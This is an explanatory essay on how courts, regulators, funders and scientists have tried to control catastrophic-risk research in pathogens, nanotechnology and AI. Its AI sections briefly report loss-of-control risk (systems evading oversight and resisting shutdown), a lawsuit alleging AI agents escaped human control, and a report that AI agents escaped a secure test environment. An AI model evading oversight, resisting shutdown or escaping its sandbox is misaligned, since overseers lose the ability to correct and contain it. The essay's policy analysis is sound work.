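# Catastrophic Risk from AI, Nanotechnology and Pathogen Research: Proposals for Oversight by Courts and Regulators

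## Why three fields of research raised the question of legal control

Some scientific research carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, cites a benchmark that would exclude an event that killed 10,000 people but include one that killed ten million. Wilson wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, around 2012, and treated three fields as one legal problem: the engineering of pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents of disease), nanotechnology (materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across) and artificial intelligence. In all three, people disagree about who should decide whether worrying research goes ahead and what powers the decision-maker should have.

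### The three scenarios

In the pathogen scenario, a laboratory makes a microbe deadlier or more contagious than its natural relatives. The microbe then escapes through an infected worker or a leaking pipe, or somebody steals it or rebuilds it from the published method. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious, altering it so that it spread readily among ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. The natural virus had trouble passing between humans, but it had by then killed 346 people, about 60 percent of those with reported infections. That percentage overstates its deadliness, since many infections went unreported. Defenders of the work argued that nature might produce such a virus anyway and that it was better to understand it beforehand.

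Wilson's examples of laboratory accidents include a fatal release of smallpox in 1978, escapes of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and a press review of more than 100 accidents and lost shipments at American laboratories between 2003 and 2007. None of these came close to a catastrophe, so they are much better evidence that pathogens can escape than that an escape could be catastrophic. There is even less evidence of deliberate misuse. In the worst attack Wilson describes, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 12 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical rather than a pathogen.

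The US government nonetheless took the danger seriously enough to bar federal funding in July 2026 for a category it calls dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The barred category covers work that could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, with serious consequences for society. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Scientists are split over it. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

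Concern about nanotechnology centered on molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with tiny machines. If such machines could also copy themselves using whatever matter was nearby, they might multiply out of control and consume living things across the planet. The engineer K. Eric Drexler named this outcome "gray goo" in a 1986 book, and by 2004 he regretted coining the phrase. People could also use the technology to cause harm deliberately, because a workshop that could make almost anything cheaply could make weapons cheaply, including kinds that nobody has yet designed. The machines remain hypothetical, and of the three dangers this one seems to get the least official attention in 2026.

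Wilson thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger, and grouped AI with nanotechnology as a danger for coming decades. His judgement about AI is now out of date. One fear is loss of control, meaning that an AI system operates outside anyone's power to correct it or switch it off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, covers this risk. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the danger would arise if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. ASIS International reports that some experts call this implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter.

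The other fear about AI is that it will work as intended for a user who wants to kill a great many people. Here the AI and pathogen scenarios overlap. The Trump administration warned in its AI plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens.

Worry about AI has spread well beyond specialists. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Polls are not evidence of how large the danger is, but they do help show what voters might accept. Public opinion is less drastic than the 73 percent figure suggests, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans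 want AI development slowed, not stopped.

### What the cases have in common

A volunteer in a drug trial consents to its risks, and so, in effect, does a technician who takes a job in a high-security laboratory. A person on another continent who would die in a pandemic caused by the laboratory's work has agreed to nothing, and will probably never learn that the experiment took place. This is the simplest reason for giving somebody other than the researcher a say. But restricting research also affects people who have not consented, including those who would have lived because of a new vaccine. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, made a version of this complaint about the July 2026 policy, arguing that closing down broad categories of research would weaken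 the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

The chance of disaster is also disputed, and experience is little help in estimating it when the event has never happened. Even researchers who know the work well can fail to predict its results. Australian researchers trying only to sterilise mice created a mousepox virus with a fatality rate of 100 percent.

Societies mostly learn safety from accidents. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why, and the next bridge stands. That method fails if the first accident kills a large part of humanity, so Wilson concludes that a clean record so far is no reason to relax. This argument has force, but it is not enough on its own, because one can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology. It has to be combined with a judgement of how probable the disaster is, and the parties disagree about that.

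Finally, the people who understand the research best usually want to do it. They have careers in it, and most of them sincerely think it worthwhile. In *The Black Hole Case*, a study of a dispute in physics, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) observed that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in keeping a scientific career or in staying alive. A judge or regulator may therefore have trouble finding an adviser who is both neutral and competent.

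### Joy's proposal to give up some research

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, brought these fears together for a wide public. Its author, Bill Joy, was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and under robotics he included computers more intelligent than people. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication. Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and the resources of a large state. Joy thought the new technologies would require neither, so a small group or even one person could do damage on a scale once possible only for governments, and whatever they released might keep multiplying.

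Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up lines of work too dangerous to pursue. He also wanted scientists to take something like a doctor's oath and refuse work that could cause great harm. Critics responded within months. Kurzweil (2000), an inventor and writer on the future of technology, thought the advances were inevitable and argued instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, read Joy as asking researchers to give up all three fields and everything associated with them, and called the idea unrealistic. Others said that Joy had considered the machines but ignored the societies that would use them.

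Eight years later, *Wired* noted that none of the technologies had reached the level Joy feared. His grouping of them outlasted his proposal to relinquish research. In *Catastrophe*, the federal judge Richard Posner (2004) considered engineered pandemics and AI alongside other threats of extinction, and wanted law and economics to join the physical sciences in assessing them. That moved the discussion toward institutions, where relinquishment had been weakest, since somebody must choose which research to give up and somebody must hold scientists who disagree to that choice.

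### Control before the fact and after it

The law can act on dangerous research before or after harm occurs. Beforehand, it can require permission, attach conditions to funding, or stop the work with an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Afterward, it can make the people responsible pay damages to the injured, or impose penalties such as fines and prison.

Making companies pay for accidents also gives them a reason to prevent them. The appeal of this approach is that no official has to guess which research is dangerous. But the deterrent weakens as the potential harm grows. A laboratory can pay out only what it owns or has insured, so a disaster costing a thousand times that sum deters its owners no more than one that merely bankrupts them. Johnson gives the extreme example of the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together. If it destroyed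 the planet, the law would allow a claim for damages, but nobody would be left to bring one.

Acting beforehand avoids that absurdity but raises a harder question. Johnson points out that the two sides in a lawsuit over an accident almost always agree that an injury occurred, while a lawsuit to prevent an accident rests on a prediction of injury. A motorist who drives carelessly all day without hitting anyone has violated nobody's legal rights. Any system of prior control will therefore stop some research that would have done no harm, and courts and regulators will rarely find out which.

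### What a court, an agency and a funder can order

A court can consider a dangerous experiment only after somebody sues. In US federal courts, that person needs standing, meaning a real, personal injury or a credible threat of one, and must also show that the defendant is breaking a law or about to break one. A judge who accepts the case can award money or issue an injunction, including a preliminary one that lasts while the case is pending, and can punish a defendant who disobeys. An injunction generally binds only the parties to the case, so a rival laboratory remains free to carry on. Judges do sometimes issue orders based on the mere prospect of harm, such as restraining orders against violent partners and orders that protect trade secrets. Outside such settings, Johnson found, injunctions against a mere chance of future injury are rare.

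An agency can act without waiting for a plaintiff. Within the powers a legislature gives it, it can write rules for a whole field, require tests or a licence, inspect premises, and fine or close those who break the rules. Its rules also make a judge's work easier. Johnson imagines a "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" and remarks that a court would readily have granted an injunction if the collider had violated one of its standards, but no such body existed. Such gaps are common where research is new. Wilson cites a 2007 finding by congressional auditors that no single US agency was responsible for tracking and assessing the risks of the laboratories in question.

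A funder's simplest power is to refuse a grant. Funders can also attach conditions to a grant and enforce them while the work is under way. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federally funded researchers who find that their project may have become DGOF research must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and their eligibility for new ones for up to five years. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also refers to June 2025 instructions on terminating or suspending work already in progress.

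Conditions on federal funding do not bind every institution. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must also report its privately funded DGOF work. The government only strongly encourages institutions that take none to follow similar procedures, and hints that refusal may count against them later. It concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Funding conditions have even less force in AI, because large companies pay for the most advanced models themselves and there is no research grant to withdraw.

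### Colliders and the competing answers

Particle colliders fall outside the three fields, but their opponents raised the question of legal control in its purest form when they asked judges to stop an experiment because it might destroy the Earth. No court ruled on whether the danger was real. Johnson, who expected that the next case might involve genetic engineering, nanotechnology or intelligent machines, wrote about the dispute partly as preparation. In 2026, Florida asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). Advocacy groups also sued five AI developers in San Francisco that year, alleging that AI agents had already escaped human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

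There are several competing approaches to controlling research in these fields. The oldest leaves the decision to researchers and their laboratories, who know the work and can act fastest. Ordinary product law regulates what people make and sell, but not the research itself. Johnson thinks judges can weigh even extreme risks fairly if they have the right methods. Review boards would examine proposed experiments one at a time and recommend for or against them. Under licensing, a government agency would have to approve certain work, such as training a very powerful AI model, before it could begin. Wilson wants a treaty covering all three fields, applied by an international body of experts, because no country has authority over another's scientists.

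## Leaving the decision to researchers and laboratories

Researchers tend to notice a hazard first, sometimes years before any official has heard of the technique, and they can stop work immediately. A regulator has to consult the same few specialists anyway, and they may be using a different method by the time it has written a rule. Scientists also fear that an official with the power to stop dangerous research will use it against research that is merely unpopular.

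A rule that held up medical research for a few years would also cause deaths, though nobody could identify the victims afterwards. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The essay still calls for slower AI development, so he does not treat the harm from delay as decisive.

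These arguments would count for little if researchers never restrained themselves. In 1974 some of them did.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria that would copy it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but shelved the experiment after colleagues objected that the altered bacteria might infect people.

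In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine others published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would have given bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would have combined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, with DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose laboratories had developed the method these experiments would use. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

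The signers had also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants, most of them biologists, decided that nearly all the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They proposed two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Biologists had not yet bred such bacteria, so some experiments had to wait. The participants thought nobody should yet attempt a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

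The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had meanwhile set up a group of outside experts, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, to turn such ideas into rules. The resulting NIH Guidelines, published in June 1976, sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and required each institution to have its own biohazards committee. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's proposals as the model for these rules. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience accumulated and no harm appeared. The advisory committee later reviewed proposed human gene therapy trials in public, until NIH ended that role in 2019.

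Asilomar is the best evidence for self-government, but it supports only a fairly narrow claim. Scientists spotted the hazard, voluntarily paused their work for some months and designed sensible precautions. But from 1976 they relied on a government funder to enforce those precautions, and its rules bound only the laboratories that took its money. The organisers also limited the meeting to accidents and left out deliberate misuse, which is half of the present worry about pathogens.

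### Cambridge, Massachusetts, takes up the decision

The scientists at Asilomar had not consulted the people who lived near their laboratories. In 1976 Harvard University planned to convert a laboratory for P3 experiments, the second most dangerous class, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. The city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences. The radical science magazine Science for the People reported in its *Current Opinion* that at the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work. The council later extended the moratorium by four months.

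It also appointed a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a former councillor and a public health nurse. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council wrote most of the board's recommendations into law the next month. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci first proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, then voted for the ordinance when the amendment failed.

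The ordinance required laboratories to write safety manuals and train their staff, and it set up a city committee to review the manuals. Unlike NIH's rules, it applied to everyone in Cambridge, regardless of who funded the work. The city still relied heavily on federal expertise. Under the amended *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (City of Cambridge, 2022), changes to the federal guidelines take effect locally unless the health commissioner acts on them within sixty days.

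The Cambridge case weakens the argument from expertise. People with no background in the field learned enough to question specialists and reach a defensible decision, though the process delayed one class of experiments by seven months. The case also reflects well on the scientists, because a panel with no careers at stake examined their rules at length and changed little. It would have been a better test if the panel had not relied on the same scientific community for most of its evidence.

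Harvard, however, lobbied for federal standards that would override local ones, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes. Congress debated bills on recombinant DNA but passed none. The ordinance did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Cambridge Day, a local news site, even credits the local debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. That is hard to show, since Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, but a company choosing a site may well prefer a known rule to the chance of a sudden ban.

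### Is there a constitutional right to do research?

If research is a constitutional right in the United States, a city council cannot simply vote to stop it. Robertson (1978), in *Scientist's Right to Research*, found such a right in the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Scientists have a right to publish their findings, but a government that could forbid every experiment could prevent publication without censoring journals. Robertson therefore argued that the protection must also cover research, as a necessary step towards speech.

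Even on this view, a legislature could require laboratories to have airlocks, because the argument depends on why the government is acting. A rule against releasing a virus targets a physical act, and would apply equally to someone who learned nothing from it. A rule against finding out how a virus spreads, made because someone might misuse the answer, targets knowledge and is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Many rules for dangerous research have both purposes. A ban on making bird flu more contagious, for example, prevents such a virus from escaping and also prevents researchers from learning how to make one.

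Critics think the argument is too broad, since almost any conduct can produce something worth talking about. Keane argued for more limited protection in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* suggests asking whether a restriction affects an individual right or mainly concerns the general welfare, and leaving the second kind to elected representatives rather than judges.

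Courts have given Robertson's theory little support. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* notes that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether a right to research exists. Federal appeals courts struck down bans on fetal experimentation in Louisiana, Utah and Arizona, but they did so because the laws were too vague for doctors to know what they prohibited. States can create their own right to research, as California's voters did for stem cell research in 2004, when they also approved $3 billion to fund it. For pathogen research, the question has limited practical importance because the main federal restrictions are conditions on grants, and a right to do an experiment would not oblige the government to fund it.

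### How AI companies' safety frameworks work

Until recently, almost the only limits on AI companies were their own policies, typically safety frameworks. Under such a framework, the company names in advance some capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company must add stronger safeguards, for example against theft or misuse, before releasing it or, in stricter versions, before training it further. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to the trade blog SmarterX, a doubling in the rate of progress would trigger it.

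This resembles the Asilomar scheme of matching precautions to risk and has a similar advantage, since the company can agree with its critics on what evidence would change its behaviour without agreeing today on how dangerous AI will become. But the company itself chooses the threshold, designs the test and judges the result, and it can rewrite the policy.

Anthropic did rewrite it in February 2026, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. In an essay that June, quoted by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation the world lacks. Such a pause, it argued, could even make everyone less safe by letting the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

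The argument is reasonable, but any company could make it at any time, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made the original promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it binds the company when pausing would hurt its business. Amodei still says his company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves the decision to the discretion of executives at the time, which the earlier commitment was meant to limit.

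On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers specifically had the February change in mind. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signers, including a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, run AI businesses themselves, so they also have a commercial interest in the dispute.

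Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company puts pressure on careless ones. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field.

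The essay also contained some evidence of restraint. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had forced the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones, and it had begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic chose that length itself.

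### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

If a company would lose its place by pausing alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to pause together, but US antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. These include agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

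The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged, as Felstead explains. A company that decides on its own to stop, even under heavy public pressure, runs little risk because it has made no agreement. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test all their models and order them all to pause if one failed. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failure would still hold back another's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk. It is also the most likely to work, because it would include notification duties, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, but each of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

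Pleading safety may not help. The Supreme Court rejected that defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that such bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation that would come first. Felstead warned in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter useful joint work such as safety testing.

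The lawsuit was filed in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei's first essay proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the proposal the same day. Amodei recognised the legal difficulty and wrote that the government did not need to take part in the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. Both remarks appear in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

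Six days after the essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in federal court in San Francisco. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so they are overcharged if the improvements slow down and the price stays the same (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and an injunction against the agreement. They concede that any slowdown has not yet appeared in products.

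The plaintiffs are using the waiver request as evidence against the companies. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's question about legality as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof of intent. The plaintiffs dispute who gets to decide. They do not call the safety concerns fake, or object to regulation or to the companies asking for an exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Public praise for somebody's essay may not be enough to prove an agreement. The court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December 2026.

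Public officials have given the companies contradictory advice. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged them to coordinate a slowdown (Senator Gounardes's office, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or keeping out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

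A full exemption may not be necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes several routes to joint safety work and argues that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct needing special protection. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Such a statute would also take the most important decision, whether to stop, away from developers.

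### Conflict of interest and the record

The main objection to leaving the decision to researchers and companies is that they gain from going ahead while strangers bear much of the risk. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises this objection to Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing down. The sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The objection applies even to sincere people, because those with a great deal to gain can honestly persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable.

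Interested parties sometimes restrain themselves, so the crude form of the objection, that they never do, is false. Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic delayed a model without an incident forcing it to.

But restraint has been easiest where scientists had least to lose. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, as the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged, so scientists who paused lost some months and perhaps some priority over rivals. Two years later, researchers were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had an obvious market. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said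 they destroyed the material and began again, but the public learned of the breach only months later. Nobody was hurt, and one breach does not discredit a profession, but this one happened under much weaker commercial pressure than AI companies now face.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. Self-government would leave the decision to these experts, who were asking for outside help. Amodei has reached a similar position,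 and his November essay proposes a law with compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

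## Regulating products instead of research: nanotechnology

Governments leave most research alone. Companies sell the resulting products, and an agency steps in when there is evidence that a product hurts people. The main advantage of this approach for a dangerous new field is that the regulator has a product to examine. A toxicologist can measure how much of a powder a worker inhales and how much of it makes a rat ill, but can't run such tests on research that has not yet produced anything. The approach also avoids most of the constitutional problems raised by rules aimed at knowledge.

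Nanotechnology is the best available test of regulating products instead of research. Around 2000, some well-informed people feared that the field could end life on Earth, and campaigners soon asked governments to stop part of the research. Governments instead funded more research and later regulated some of the products as chemicals.

### Self-copying machines and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed bacteria-sized machines, called assemblers, that would bond molecules together in a programmed order. Living cells build themselves from molecules, so he had some reason to think this possible. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything large, so Drexler proposed that it first copy itself, that the two then build two more, and so on. If each round takes 1,000 seconds, ten hours allows 36 doublings, which gives more than 68 billion machines. In less than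 two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler noted that the supply of chemicals would run out long before then. Uncontrolled replication of this kind, known as grey goo, would require somebody to make an assembler that could find its raw materials outdoors, as bacteria do.

Some chemists thought assemblers impossible. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atom they were holding. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in cells bring molecules together without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of things that living bodies make. They never settled the matter. Foresight Institute's *Reynolds on EPA nanotech meeting* quotes the law professor Glenn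 Reynolds, who suspected that many "it's impossible" claims came from fear of ethical or regulatory scrutiny. Even if he was right about the motive, Smalley's chemistry could still have been correct.

By 2003 fear of grey goo had spread well beyond engineers. Joy's essay had publicised it, and Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* describes how Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* turned it into popular fiction. Specialists, however, were becoming less worried about an accident. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) cites an analysis by Robert Freitas and concludes that grey goo would be virtually impossible to cause by accident and quite difficult to cause on purpose.

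Drexler himself went further in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturers would have no use for free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could do the same work with machinery fixed in place, making small parts from chemicals its owner supplied and joining them into larger ones. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but no machine inside it could move about, feed on its surroundings or copy itself. A replicator that survived outdoors would need all those abilities in one tiny machine, so somebody would have to design it deliberately, with great difficulty and little to gain.

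Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator. But they were more concerned about ordinary weapons made with the new technology, because these would be easier to build and would attract more money. Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of goo had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. If he was right, product regulation handles the remaining danger badly, because a consumer safety agency has no authority over what an army builds and can't treat harmfulness as grounds for recalling a weapon.

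### Guidelines, a moratorium or light regulation

In 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop to draft rules for this hypothetical industry. Reynolds reprints the main principles of the resulting Foresight Guidelines. Nobody was to build a replicator that could copy itself in a natural environment. Developers were to avoid designs that could evolve and to make any replicating system traceable. Insurers might give discounts to companies that certified compliance, and only people who accepted the guidelines would get the most advanced manufacturing tools. The drafters had Asilomar in mind, but they had no funder like NIH to enforce the rules, so compliance was voluntary.

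The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation that had opposed genetically modified crops, wanted governments to act immediately. It first called for a moratorium in 2002, after researchers reported nanoparticles in the livers of laboratory animals, according to Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) again called for an immediate halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials. In the full report, the group also opposed molecular manufacturing "even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it, as quoted in Reason's *The Smaller the Better*. In April 2003, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* cited the lack of safety tests and called for a moratorium that would also cover nanomaterials made in laboratories.

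In January, ETC wanted to pause sales where the hazard was a product and research where it was a future machine. The distinction was sensible, but ETC had blurred it by April. Scientific American's *Nanotech* described the demand as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until laboratories had standard rules for handling the particles. Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), a statement from Phoenix's own organisation, attacked a halt to all research and development, which is more than ETC had asked for in January. Other environmentalists also doubted a moratorium. Reynolds cites a study commissioned by Greenpeace that called it "unpractical and probably damaging", though the study warned that one might come anyway if the industry failed to regulate itself.

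Reynolds compared three policies: prohibition, confinement to the military, and light regulation of civilian work. He thought prohibition would fail, first because the banned work would be hard to define. A ban on assemblers alone would permit all the research leading up to them, while a ban on everything at that scale would also cover chip-making and much of biology. Enforcement would be even harder, because the usual tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves, and inspectors would have nothing as conspicuous as a uranium plant to look for. A ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the work might also be worse than none, if hostile states did the rest and nobody else knew how to defend against them.

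Military control would put defence officials in charge of cures for disease, and secrecy would prevent the open testing that finds faults in designs. Reynolds recalls that US atomic energy law made some ideas secret from the moment somebody had them. A small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its own executives could not legally see the invention without security clearance.

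He preferred light regulation but wanted some controls on research. Laboratories working on replicators would have to prevent escapes, for example by making the machines depend on elements not found in nature. He considered abuse a bigger problem than accidents, and suggested licences for the people doing the riskiest work, export controls, professional ethics, and encrypted instructions that would be hard to reprogram. He admitted that determined offenders could get around most of these measures.

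Reynolds based his case on recombinant DNA, which he called the century's most successful example of technology control. But those rules applied to experiments, and scientists adopted them before anyone had been hurt. His best precedent therefore supports early control of research, provided the rules are flexible and scientists help to write them. UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002), reporting on an earlier version of his study, noted that he sat on the Foresight Institute's board, so he was not a neutral judge of its guidelines.

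*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, describes nanoparticles as one small area of the field, but the one in which uncertainty about health and the environment needed immediate research. The academies rejected a moratorium and thought self-replicating machines too remote to need regulation. They wanted regulators to treat a nanoscale version of a familiar chemical as a new substance, and companies to avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until more was known. These proposals were a rather cautious form of product regulation, since they did not wait for proof of harm.

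### From catastrophe to toxic particles

The nanotechnology sold in shops had little to do with the kind Drexler described. *Prometheus Reimagined* (Lin, 2013) distinguishes active nanotechnology, which would include molecular machines, from passive nanotechnology, which uses very small particles because they behave differently from larger pieces of the same material. Sock makers add nanoscale silver because it kills bacteria especially well. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, becomes transparent in sunscreen when the particles are small enough.

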